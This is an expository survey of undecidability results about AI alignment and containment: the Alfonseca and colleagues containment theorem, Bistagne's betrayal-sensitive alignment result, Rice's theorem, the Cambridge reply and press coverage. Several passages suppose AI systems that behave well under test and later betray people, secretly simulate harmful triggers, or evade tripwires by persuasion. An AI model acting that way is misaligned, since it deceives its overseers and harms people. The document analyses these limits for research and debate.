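The hardness proof adapts a construction in Dartmouth's *Chapter 7 Supplemental Notes* (2011). It starts with any problem whose "yes" cases have the form "there exists y such that for all z, R(x, y, z)". For each x, the proof constructs a program that, on input w, searches for a counterexample to each y from 0 to w, meaning a z for which R(x, y, z) is false. The program does harm once it has found counterexamples to them all. If x is a "yes" case, some y has no counterexample, so the program never finishes its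 search when w is at least y, and it does harm on at most finitely many inputs. If x is a "no" case, every y has a counterexample, so the program does harm on every input.

If "fails" means never giving an approved answer, the requirement becomes "there exists N such that for all n beyond N there exists t by which the program has given one". This requirement is in Σ3, one level higher. Kaminski and Katoen cite the standard result that the corresponding problem for halting is Σ3-complete.

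For programs that toss coins, the requirement that the probability of harm be at most e is in co-RE for any fraction e. A verifier with the program's text can calculate the probability of harm within t steps exactly, by going through the finitely many possible results of the coin tosses. This probability never falls as t grows. If the probability over the whole endless run is greater than e, it already exceeds e at some finite t, and a verifier that tries larger and larger t will find it. The requirement is also hard for co-RE if e is less than 1, because the wrapper does harm with probability 1 if T stops and probability 0 if T runs forever.

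Changing "at most e" to "less than e" moves the problem to Σ2. A probability that rises towards e without passing it may or may not have e as its limit, so one now has to show that it stays below e by some fixed margin. To show hardness, Kaminski and Katoen use a program that picks an input at random, with every input having a nonzero chance, and simulates another program on it. If the first program does harm whenever the simulation halts, its probability of harm is less than 1 exactly when the other program fails to halt on some input. Detecting programs that fail to halt on some input is Σ2-complete. Running the first program with probability e, and doing nothing otherwise, extends the result to any e above 0. A regulator would hardly care whether a limit of 1% includes exactly 1%, so the class of a requirement is a poor guide to its practical importance.

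Some requirements can be confirmed but not refuted, the reverse of "never does harm". For example, "calls the audit function when run on input 0" is in RE because observing one call confirms it, but a program that has not yet made the call may still do so.

| Requirement | Form of the definition | Complete for | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every compliant program? |
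|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the audit function on input 0 | There exists a time | Σ1 (RE) | No | Yes |
| Never does harm on any input | For all inputs and times | Π1 (co-RE) | Yes | No |
| Probability of harm at most e, with e below 1 | For all times | Π1 (co-RE) | Yes | No |
| Probability of harm less than e, with e above 0 | There exists a margin, for all times | Σ2 | No | No |
| Gives an approved answer on every input | For all inputs, there exists a time | Π2 | No | No |
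| Publishes the same output whatever the secret | For all published items, there exists a time | Π2 | No | No |
| Does harm on only finitely many inputs | There exists a limit, for all later inputs and times | Σ2 | No | No |
| Gives an approved answer on all but finitely many inputs | There exists a limit, for all later inputs there exists a time | Σ3 | No | No |

### What testing can establish

A test suite runs a program on finitely many inputs for finitely many steps. If the program does harm during a test, it is unsafe, whatever it does later. If it passes, it may still be unsafe, because for any test suite one can write a program that passes every test and then does harm on an untested input or at a later step. This limit does not depend on the halting problem and applies to anyone who only observes a program's behavior over an unbounded domain. The co-RE result shows that no method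 can confirm the safety of every safe program, even if it also reads the code.

Pérez-Acle measured how often short tests miss unsafe programs, using 2.2 million randomly generated programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but 30.2% of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random programs that do harm mostly do it early, so a fairly short test catches them. Nothing suggests that the same holds for programs designed or trained to behave well under test.

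A program's harm can also come late without any intent to deceive. Pérez-Acle tested one that does harm if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and it passed every test up to a million steps. A similar program, built around the false claim that every square is below one million, did harm at step 1,001. A tester who had stopped at step 1,000 would have seen no harm from either program.

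For requirements higher in the hierarchy, testing can also fail programs that comply. Pérez-Acle's confidentiality test compared what a program had published after a fixed number of steps for each value of the secret. However long the test ran, it wrongly failed up to 0.37% of the compliant programs of a given length. At 4,096 steps it wrongly failed 5,434 programs. Each of them published the same endless sequence at two different speeds, depending on the secret, so one run was ahead of the other when the test stopped.

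Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that alignment cannot be formally certified over unbounded input domains, partly because every non-trivial alignment property is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. This claim is too strong if it means nobody can certify any such system, since some wrappers that run forever are easy to prove safe.

### Bistagne's "Alignment is Hard"

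Alexander Bistagne applied the looping problem to alignment in "Alignment is Hard: An Uncomputable Alignment Problem", a paper posted on the discussion site LessWrong. In *Proving Computational Hardness of Verifying Alignment Desirata*, the page that sought funding for the work, Bistagne starts by arguing that if nobody can tell that a black-box program will loop forever, nobody can verify that a black-box agent will care about people forever instead of eventually betraying them.

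According to the theorem, verifying "nontrivial betrayal-sensitive alignment" is co-RE-hard for an agent whose code never changes, whose architecture is Turing-complete, and whose environment a Turing machine can simulate. Informally, "betrayal-sensitive" means that an agent does not count as aligned if it eventually betrays people, however long it behaves well first. The reduction is from the complement of the halting problem. In a version of the wrapper, the agent cooperates while it silently simulates T and betrays people if T halts, so it stays loyal if and only if T runs forever. Bistagne first gave the class as "CoR" and then corrected it to co-RE.

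Hardness for co-RE shows that no procedure can confirm every aligned agent, but not that a procedure can detect every betrayal. That also requires membership in co-RE, which depends on what counts as betrayal. If betrayal is a recognisable act, the search in rounds will find it. If an agent can also betray people by never giving help it owes them, alignment has the same form as "gives an approved answer on every input", and even betrayal may be impossible to confirm.

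The Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, rejected the paper, and Bistagne later found "serious sequencing issues and unnecessary definitions" in the draft. A planned extension of the result to agents that can change their own code was never completed. Bistagne closed the project after spending about $6,000, judging the results "not especially clear".

A reader of the LessWrong post objected that the halting problem does not stop anyone from building a program that they can prove will halt, or one that they can prove will not. The author agreed that the result shows only that *testing* alignment, meaning determining by any method (not just by running trials) whether an arbitrary agent is aligned, is uncomputable. The author also agreed that uncomputability is a claim about the worst case, and considered changing "uncomputable alignment problem" to "uncomputable alignment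 test".

The same reader admitted that many developers seem to build programs more or less at random and then check them for alignment. The author hoped such proofs would persuade regulators to ignore claims by makers of opaque systems that they can detect whether an agent is aligned. The theorem gives regulators grounds to reject any claim to have a detector that works on every agent, but it does not contradict a company's claim to have verified one agent of its own design.

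## The argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Six computer scientists had already used a wrapper program to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an AI that would outdo the best human minds in practically every field. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues set out the argument in a 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, and published a revised version under the same title in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021. The 2021 version made the news.

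The argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of ways to control a superintelligence. People could limit what the machine is able to do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world, or they could try to give it aims that suit humanity. Both approaches can fail, because a completely isolated machine is useless, and a machine told to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run simulations of happy thoughts instead. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore ask whether an algorithm could examine each run of the machine in advance and allow only the harmless ones.

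### The theorem about harm

Let R be the machine's program and D its input, which for a superintelligence may be as complex as the state of the world. The argument splits containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it would not. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the run if the result is "true" and allows it if the result is "false".

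"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" proves in its Theorem 1 that the harming problem is undecidable, meaning that no program Harm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm humans. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people and takes a finite time. T can only read and write its tape, so running it harms nobody, and HaltHarm reaches the harmful operation if and only if T halts on I. If Harm existed, we could find out whether T halts on I by computing Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)). That would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

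HaltHarm differs from the wrapper W(T, x) only in taking T and x as input. W has them written into its text, so each pair gives a new program, while HaltHarm stays the same. The harming problem is therefore undecidable even if HaltHarm is the only program a checker has to examine.

The proof amounts to a many-one reduction from halting to harm, so it also shows that no procedure can confirm every harmless run. The paper concludes only that harm is undecidable.

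The whole argument, from this proof to the claim in the title, has five premises:

1. Harm is a definite outcome, so every run either harms people or does not.
2. The checker must give the right answer, in finite time, for every program and every input.
3. HaltHarm(T, I) harms people if and only if T stops on I.
4. A superintelligence can run any program on any input, and its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. The authors call this Assumption 2.
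5. Containing a machine means allowing a run if and only if it is harmless.

The theorem depends only on the premises about definite harm, the scope of the checker and HaltHarm. Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable, also depends on Assumption 2 and the definition of containment.

"Harm" is the least mathematical term in the argument. Whether a recipe for a new drug harms anyone depends on who takes it, and people disagree about whether advice to close a factory is harmful. Reading a program's text cannot settle these questions. But the theorem holds under any definition of harm that classifies HarmHumans() as harmful and a private calculation as not harmful. It does not address how difficult such a definition is to write, but even a checker that could classify the drug recipe and the factory advice would fail on HaltHarm.

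A problem is decidable only if some algorithm answers it correctly in every case. An engineer who is free to choose a design does not need a checker that works in every case. A regulator who must rule on whatever developers submit, including designs nobody has thought of yet, would want one, but the theorem shows that no such checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues also say that a solution to the harming problem would have to simulate R on D, and their abstract gives this as the reason strict containment is impossible. Their proof does not use this claim, which is false for many programs. For example, a two-state machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately never stops. A checker can determine this from the machine's rules and conclude, without simulating anything, that HaltHarm is harmless on that input. The theorem covers checkers that analyze code as well as those that simulate it, so it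 is stronger than the abstract suggests.

The premise about HaltHarm would fail if T could itself do harm and then loop, but the paper lets T range only over Turing machines, which have no contact with the outside world. A more practical worry is time. The paper compares containment with the search for "busy beavers" (the machines that write the most symbols before stopping) and mentions a six-state machine that stops only after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. Later results have overtaken part of this comparison. HaltHarm counts as harmful when its input is the six-state machine, though no physical computer could run long enough to reach the harm. The theorem is still correct because it concerns machines with unlimited time, but checking for harm only within the next century is a different problem.

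### From harm to containment

Under the paper's definition, a controller allows a run only if it is harmless and disables it only if it is harmful, so each decision answers the harming problem for that run. A method for computing Control for every program could therefore be used to compute Harm, and the corollary follows directly for arbitrary programs, without Assumption 2.

The assumption is also meant to answer a critic who accepts the theorem but replies that superintelligences are a special class of programs, like the industrial controllers that shut down after a million steps, and that harm might be decidable within this class. Alfonseca and colleagues reason that R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine because the program and the state of the world are "arbitrarily complex". They cite Turing's remark that even a person with paper, pencil and an eraser, working under strict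 discipline, is in effect a universal machine. They conclude that for their purposes a superintelligent machine includes all Turing machines, and so nobody can compute whether to contain it.

The ability to simulate every program does not by itself make a machine's harming problem undecidable. Consider a program that accepts any T and I, simulates T on I in private memory, prints "done" if the simulation ends, and does nothing else. Suppose its programming language includes HarmHumans(), but the program does not contain that operation and the simulated machines cannot reach it. The program satisfies both clauses of Assumption 2, and anyone can prove that it is harmless on every input by reading its code. Neither the program nor we can predict in general whether T will halt on I, but the program does no harm either way. Whether HaltHarm does harm, however, depends on whether T halts. The harming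 problem for a single machine is undecidable only if the harm it does depends on how arbitrary computations turn out, and Assumption 2 does not say that this would be true of a superintelligence.

The corollary is easier to defend as a claim about all superintelligences together. If a superintelligent program S is harmless on some input, then for any program T and input I, we can add to S a hidden simulation of T on I, as in the chess programs. The simulation continues even if S finishes first, and if the simulation ends, the new program calls HarmHumans(). The new program is as capable as S, only slower, and it is harmless on S's original input if and only if T runs forever on I. A checker that was right about every superintelligence would therefore solve the halting problem.

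This repair requires at least one superintelligence to be harmless on at least one input. If every run of every superintelligence were harmful, a controller that always disabled the machine would always be correct, and containment would be computable. The defensible form of the corollary therefore assumes that some superintelligence could run safely and concludes that no algorithm can pick out all the safe cases. It does not show that any particular superintelligence cannot be contained.

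The 2021 version is closer to this reading than the preprint is. The theorem, the assumption and the corollary are almost word for word the same in both, but the heading "Containment is incomputable" has become "Total containment is incomputable". The 2021 version also adds a note that the halting theorem does not mean every program is unpredictable, only that no algorithm can predict them all. A new paragraph after the corollary explains that no *single* algorithm can solve an arbitrary instance of the problem, and that in the best case people will have to live with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive".

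They also changed the motivating example. In 2016 they imagined a perfectly reliable set of control strategies and asked whether containment would then be certain. In 2021 they imagined that people had already contained the machine perfectly, so that experts could test it and decide whether to let it out, and asked whether anyone could verify that it was harmless. The new example better suits the theorem, which is about verification, but it is an awkward fit for a title about containment. Not every change made the wording more cautious. They described the necessary simulations as "infeasible" in the preprint abstract and "impossible" in the journal abstract.

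### Controllers that escape the corollary

Suppose a controller searches for a proof that a run is harmless and allows the run only if it finds one within a day. The controller always finishes, and it never allows a harmful run as long as its proof system is sound. The corollary does not apply to it because it also blocks some harmless runs.

How much the cautious controller gives up depends on the inputs. It can allow HaltHarm to run on the two-state machine, which provably never stops. It blocks HaltHarm on the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture unless it can prove the conjecture within the day, even though that run is harmless if the conjecture is true. Every sound verifier misses infinitely many safe programs, and a better proof system changes which programs are missed but still misses infinitely many. If people mostly want a superintelligence to perform runs that nobody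 can prove harmless, the cautious controller is hardly better than the sealed box. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly warn that the most secure containment could leave the AI useless. The theorem doesn't quantify the loss of usefulness, which depends on the machine and its tasks.

A containment algorithm's "error rate" can include two kinds of mistake, allowing harm and blocking something harmless. The theorem implies that an algorithm that always finishes must make at least one of these kinds of mistake, but the cautious controller shows that all its mistakes may be needless refusals. The proof therefore does not imply that some harm must go undetected.

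The paper's glossary defines containment more loosely than its algorithm does. Under the glossary's definition, a machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting "when there is a reason to predict" harm and lets it act otherwise. Read literally, this would allow a controller that looks for signs of danger for an hour, blocks the machine if it finds any and releases it if it finds none. Such a controller is easy to program but dangerous, because it will release a machine whose safety is still in doubt, and the cautious controller would not.

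A third design stops the machine without having to predict its behavior. Bostrom's list of control methods, which Alfonseca and colleagues reproduce, includes tripwires that shut the machine down when it becomes too dangerous. In the model used for the theorem, where harm is a call to HarmHumans(), a tripwire can execute R one step at a time and stop the machine just before that call. This prevents all harm without interrupting any harmless run, and nobody has to know in advance whether a run will be harmful.

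A tripwire that waits for recognisable harm can act too late. For example, a superintelligence could send a series of messages, each innocent in itself, that together persuade someone to release a virus. This is a serious objection to tripwires, but it does not rely on the halting problem. The difficulty is predicting how people and the physical world will respond to what the machine does, which would be hard even if every program were certain to stop within a minute.

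### The Cambridge response

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge answered the paper on 25 February 2021, after press summaries had presented it as showing that safe complex AI is impossible. The centre's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* accepts the theorem and traces its core to a 1953 result by the logician Henry Gordon Rice, but denies that the theorem makes work on AI safety pointless.

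Their main objection is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable, and researchers have formally verified programs as complex as an operating system. They add that Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. They think that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

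The distinction between particular and arbitrary programs does not by itself fully answer the paper's argument, because HaltHarm is a particular program and no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will do harm. An engineer who built something like HaltHarm would face this difficulty, but engineers can choose to build a different program.

CSER's second objection uses this freedom. CSER recognises that Alfonseca and colleagues saw the gap between arbitrary and particular programs and tried to close it with Assumption 2. But it argues that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, even one that surpasses people at every task they routinely face, since those tasks are not arbitrary. It also uses Turing's remark against their argument. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people carry out the ones they have reasons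 for, and we would hardly call people "unpredictable in principle".

Alfonseca and colleagues had already answered this objection in both versions of their paper. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas a superintelligence would be a program in a Turing-complete language, with powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They thought machines would need these features to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so a machine simple enough to verify could not do the work people would want from a superintelligence.

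The reply is weaker as a logical argument than as a forecast. The program that prints "I am not dangerous" can also be written in a Turing-complete language, so the choice of language does not make a program hard to verify. Neither does rich input, since the harmless simulator accepts every program as input. CSER concede more than they need to, because an AI could run any subroutine its users liked and still be provably harmless, provided that nothing it does to the outside world depends on the results in a dangerous way.

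That proviso makes the forecast plausible. A machine that designs vaccines is useful because people act on what it computes, so its results cannot stay in private memory. Somebody would have to prove that each action is safe whatever the computation returns, or check every result before acting on it. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this is possible at such a scale, while CSER believe that designers can make programs more transparent and easier to verify. Neither side offers a proof, and the halting problem does not support either view. CSER agree that complex AI may be unpredictable in practice and regard this as a major potential source of risk.

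Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that transmits missile launch codes. People still use their phones daily, confident for practical purposes that this will not happen. The paper says it is not obvious whether that confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, and accepts that computability theory cannot settle the question.

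### Stronger conclusions

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concluding that the AI control problem is not solvable. He argues that the best we can hope for is AI that is safer but not 100% safe, which he considers not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than 40 limits from mathematics, economics, control theory and AI safety, and records whether each has been proved. It lists "uncontainability" as proved, and describes it as the inability to prevent a superintelligence from harming people, if it chooses to, by recognising the intent ahead of time. The entry has no warning such as "under strict assumptions", which several others carry, although Assumption 2 seems to warrant one. Because the claim covers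 only prediction, it does not rule out tripwires.

In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy are more candid about Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable, which they list as holding "under degenerate conditions". The proof concerns an AI that takes every command literally and receives a self-defeating order. Sawsan Haider's example is "Disobey this order", which the AI can obey only by disobeying. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that the same proof would apply to human beings and to a person's attempts at self-control. The proof rules out perfect obedience to every possible order, which safety does not require. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether other kinds of control are possible, such as control by an AI that works out what people intend.

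Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* combines the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues with four others, ranging from Gödel's theorem to the difficulty of writing down human morality, and concludes that the containment problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". This conclusion depends heavily on the paper's definition of complete control, which requires people to fully predict the AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. Safety does not require full prediction. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program without doing its calculations, but one can prove that all of them will be legal. Haider's practical advice is moderate, and CSER could agree with most of it. The paper recommends accepting a small error rate, using formal verification where it helps, monitoring systems as they run and keeping people involved.

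A forum post, *The Verification Gap*, adds that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee, and cites a theorem by Conant and Ashby about regulators. Brcic and Yampolskiy read the theorem more narrowly. They note that it concerns the simplest of the *optimal* regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

Forrest Landry has argued for the strongest conclusion, that AI able to maintain itself would eventually cause human extinction whatever its makers did. The argument treats control as a loop in which a system detects what is happening, models it, simulates the effects of possible actions, compares them with its goals and corrects its course. Landry argues that each step is incomplete and that the gaps compound. The machinery also has to keep replacing its own parts, and over time the parts that persist are those whose side effects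 favour their own survival and reproduction. The conditions that suit hardware are very different from those that human bodies need. Making silicon chips, for example, involves temperatures above 1,400 °C. On Landry's account, the environment therefore gradually shifts towards one in which people cannot live.

Undecidability has at most a supporting role in Landry's argument, as one of many limits on how well a controller can model and simulate. The main premises concern selection among physical components over long periods, and the theorem about HaltHarm neither supports nor undermines them. All control is incomplete, including control of aircraft and power stations, so Landry must also show that the control that is possible falls short of the control that is necessary. No impossibility theorem provides that comparison. It requires estimates of how fast the harmful side effects would build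 up and how well the machinery, or people, could correct them.

### How the press reported it

Motherboard raised the best objection early, in its report on the preprint. It cautioned that the result was "all theory" and pointed out that people might still be able to make an algorithm behave properly to begin with, even if another algorithm can't predict its behaviour. Alfonseca was less sure that this would work for containment.

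The 2021 coverage followed a Max Planck Society press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which the German science news service idw carried on 11 January. The release says the team had shown it to be "fundamentally impossible to control" a superintelligent AI. Further down, it explains that no *single* algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm, which is what the theorem supports. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, said that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, so that nobody could tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI. This need not be dangerous, because if the AI stays switched off until the algorithm approves it, people are safe in both cases and lose only the use of the machine.

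A day later, The Next Web ran the headline *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021). Synced (2021) reported that Alfonseca also expected full control to be impossible for artificial general intelligence, machines about as intelligent as people across a wide range of fields. That claim goes beyond the paper's title but hardly beyond its proof, which never uses the premise that the machine is more intelligent than people and applies to HaltHarm, a program that is not intelligent at all.

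The claim reappeared without Alfonseca and colleagues in September 2026, when InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* relayed a report that the halting problem and Rice's theorem make it impossible to create an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safe behaviour under all conditions. The theorems do rule out an AI that could do this for *every* other AI, but they leave open whether one AI could verify another that was designed to be verified.

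In October a Ukrainian news site went further, under the headline *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). It attributed the finding to a study in the Transactions of the American Mathematical Society. One of the two barriers it described is the time needed to find the shortest route through many cities by trying every route, which it put at 77 years for 20 cities. That figure assumes about a billion routes per second and measures only how slow one method is, so it has no bearing on whether a proof of safety can exist. The article also gave the example of six safety parameters with ten settings each, which makes a million combinations, and a computer working at the same rate would check them all in a thousandth of a second.

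The other barrier is Rice's theorem, which shows where the "study" came from. The article dates the theorem to 1953 and cites no newer impossibility proof. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the theorem's source, a paper Rice published in the same journal that year. The "study" in the news in October 2026 thus appears to be a 73-year-old paper that predates the term "artificial intelligence".

Rice's paper treats programs as descriptions of sets, such as the set of inputs that a program accepts. Rice proved that if some of these sets have a given property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its set has the property. Alfonseca and colleagues use the theorem to argue that people may not even be able to recognise a superintelligence when one arrives, although Fox (2024) disputes that it applies in general to traits such as superintelligence. In the article, the theorem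 becomes the claim that nobody can prove mathematically that an AI will always behave safely. Rice did not prove this, and it is false of programs in general, since a one-line proof shows that a program that only prints one fixed, harmless sentence and stops is safe on every input.

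## Rice's theorem and which properties it covers

Rice's theorem covers a family of questions about programs, so they don't each need a new reduction. It concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on which inputs a program gives an output for and what those outputs are. For example, whether a program outputs the square of every number is a behavioural property, but whether it has fewer than a thousand lines is not, because one can add idle lines without changing the outputs.

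The theorem states that a behavioural property is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. A property that all programs have, or that none has, is called trivial, and an algorithm can decide it by always giving the same answer.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for the set of all numbers that a program outputs. Rice added that no general method can obtain "any information about the set" from the program, although special methods exist for particular cases. The general claim is true only of methods that always finish with an answer, because running a program and seeing it output 7 shows that 7 is in the set.

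### The proof, with and without silence

The proof uses a silent program, which runs forever on every input and never outputs anything. Let P be a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose the silent program lacks P. This is the case, for example, if P is "outputs 4 when given 2". Let g be any program that has P. For each program T and input x, we build a new program that treats its own input y as follows:

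1. Simulate T on x without outputting anything.
2. If the simulation ends, run g on y and output whatever g outputs.

If T stops on x, the new program has the same outputs as g, so it has P. If T runs forever, the new program never gets past the simulation, so it behaves like the silent program and lacks P. The new program therefore has P if and only if T stops on x, which makes this a many-one reduction from halting to P.

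If the silent program has P, as it does when P is "never outputs 4", we choose a program g that lacks P and build the new program in the same way. The new program behaves like g if T stops and like the silent program if T runs forever. It therefore has P if and only if T runs forever, so deciding whether T runs forever reduces to deciding whether a program has P.

P is undecidable whether or not the silent program has it. If the silent program lacks P, no procedure can confirm the absence of P in every program that lacks it. If the silent program has P, no procedure can confirm the presence of P in every program that has it, a result Rice proved as a separate corollary.

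A program that does nothing forever never performs a forbidden act, so it counts as safe, and the problem of deciding whether a program runs forever reduces to deciding whether a program has the never-harm property. If g is a program that immediately emits the forbidden string, the construction gives the wrapper W(T, x) from the earlier sections.

Applying the theorem to harm requires defining a program's behaviour as everything it emits, whether or not its run ends. Textbooks usually count only the outputs of finished runs. On that definition, a program that emits the forbidden string and then loops forever behaves exactly like the silent program, so "never harms" would not be a behavioural property. The proof still works under the broader definition if the new program passes on g's outputs as they appear.

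Many proofs cover only one of the two cases and leave the other to symmetry. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, assumes that the silent program lacks the property and deals with the alternative in parentheses. This is enough to prove undecidability, but "never harms" falls under the alternative, where the reduction starts from looping instead of halting.

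Rice showed that the problem remains undecidable even for programs that finish on every input. One such program, on input n, simulates T on x for n steps, emits the forbidden string if T has stopped by then, and finishes. If T stops after 9,000 steps, the program emits the string on every input from 9,000 upwards. If T runs forever, the program never emits it and is therefore safe. Each run is short and easy to check, but there are infinitely many inputs, and an algorithm that could always tell whether such a program is safe would decide the looping problem. The industrial controllers described earlier were different because one fixed limit applied to all their runs.

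### The undecidability proof of Melo and colleagues

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to inner alignment, or whether a model pursues the objective its makers specified. They assume the makers wrote the objective as a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and approves or rejects the pair. The judge approves at least one output for every input and rejects at least one output for some input. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output on every input, and the paper concludes that no program can decide this for arbitrary models.

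The formal proof takes a Turing machine M and an input i, and builds a model M′ that first simulates M on i. If M halts, M′ then computes a function that has the alignment property. If M does not halt, M′ never finishes the simulation and outputs nothing. The proof assumes that M′ lacks the property in this second case, so it works only if a model that never outputs anything counts as misaligned.

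The proof's step is correct if an aligned model must produce a judge-approved output on every input, because the silent program is then misaligned. If an aligned model only has to avoid outputs the judge rejects, the silent program is aligned. M′ is then aligned whether or not M halts, and a verifier could classify every M′ correctly by always answering "aligned".

Melo and colleagues leave unclear whether a silent program counts as aligned. They propose that the judge also require a model to halt, which would make silence misaligned. But the later, published version of the paper also describes alignment as "never producing harmful output", and a silent program meets that description.

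The conclusion holds whether or not silence counts as aligned. If it does, M′ can take an input for which the judge rejects some output, simulate M on i, and give the rejected output if the simulation ends. M′ is then aligned if and only if M runs forever on i. As with the requirements compared earlier, a tester can find every model that gives a rejected output, but if silence counts as misaligned, no procedure can confirm every failure to give an approved one.

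The proof also uses the letter i both for M's fixed input and for the input that M′ receives. If M′ ran M on whatever input it received, its behaviour would depend on whether M halts on every input, which is a different problem. The wrapper avoids this by writing M's fixed input into the text of M′ as a constant.

The paper's stated aim is to "reduce the decidability of the alignment problem to that of the Halting Problem". Taken literally, this is the wrong direction, because it would show only that alignment is no harder than halting. But the construction goes in the right direction, turning a question about halting into a question about the alignment of M′.

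In May 2025, Scientific Reports published a revised version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). It leaves the formal proof unchanged and keeps the sentence about its direction, but corrects a slip in the informal argument before the proof. In that argument, a model runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. In both versions, the model gives a misaligned output if the verifier calls it aligned. The preprint repeated the verdict "aligned" for the case where the model gives an aligned output, and the published version changed it to "misaligned".

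This informal argument is more robust than the formal proof because it does not rely on the model producing no output. If the verifier always finishes, the model can then produce an output. The model must also give approved outputs on all other inputs, because otherwise a verdict of "misaligned" could be correct.

### Properties the theorem does not cover

Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine. The statement is false without the word "behavioural", because "has at most 100 states" is a non-trivial property that one can decide by counting the states.

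The theorem does not cover properties of a program's code, its running time or how it reaches its answers, since programs with identical outputs can differ in all of these. In their published paper, Melo and colleagues list "ever reaches a certain internal state" among the properties that Rice's theorem makes undecidable, and *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) treats entering a "harmful" state as a semantic property. But two programs can give the same outputs while passing through different internal states, so the theorem applies only if a program's outputs determine whether it reaches the state.

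A property outside Rice's theorem may still be undecidable. One example is whether a program ever reaches a particular internal state. A program can simulate a machine T on input x and enter that state if and only if T halts, so a decider for this property would solve the halting problem.

| Property of a program | Behavioural? | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the square of every number | Yes | No | Rice's theorem |
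| Never emits the forbidden string | Yes | No | Rice's theorem |
| Has at most 100 states | No | Yes | One can count them |
| Stops within five steps on input 0 | No | Yes | One can run it for five steps |
| Ever reaches a certain internal state | No | No | It can enter the state when a simulation of T ends |
| Stops within n³ + 1,000 steps on every input of length n | No | No | It can spend part of its time simulating T, and overrun only if T stops |

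Teachers and researchers apply the theorem to AI. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that students who have just proved it look for products whose advertised claims would require deciding a behavioural property of arbitrary programs. Its examples are automated content moderation, code review and the verification of "aligned" behaviour. The exercise is good, but moderation is a poor example because a moderation filter examines posts, and Rice's theorem is about deciding properties of programs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more careful about scope. It uses undecidability to argue against a general procedure for certifying alignment, but grants that some restricted systems and alignment properties may not be hard to verify.

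### Fox's objection

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Matthew Fox argues that many of the properties people want in an AI are not behavioural. Fox calls any set of Turing machines a "trait", and accepts that non-trivial behavioural traits are undecidable and that combining behavioural traits with "and" and "or" always gives another behavioural trait. If everything people wanted from an AI were behavioural, no algorithm could decide which machines qualified, unless the combination were trivial.

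Fox argues that intelligence depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers were. Morality may also depend on speed. Fox imagines an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren. It has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. A machine that always deliberates too long in such situations never acts in time, and Fox would not call it moral even if it eventually reached the right answer.

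A property that sets a time limit for each input length cannot be behavioural, because one can slow down any machine that has it, without changing the machine's outputs, until it exceeds the limit.

Fox argues that a proper definition of containment would cover leaks during the computation as well as outputs. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it and then give a harmless output. Anyone watching the tape would learn the secret, although another machine with the same outputs might never write it down. Fox concedes that containment is behavioural, and so undecidable, if it concerns only outputs, and reads Alfonseca and colleagues as defining it that way. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem leaves open whether intelligence, containment and morality are decidable.

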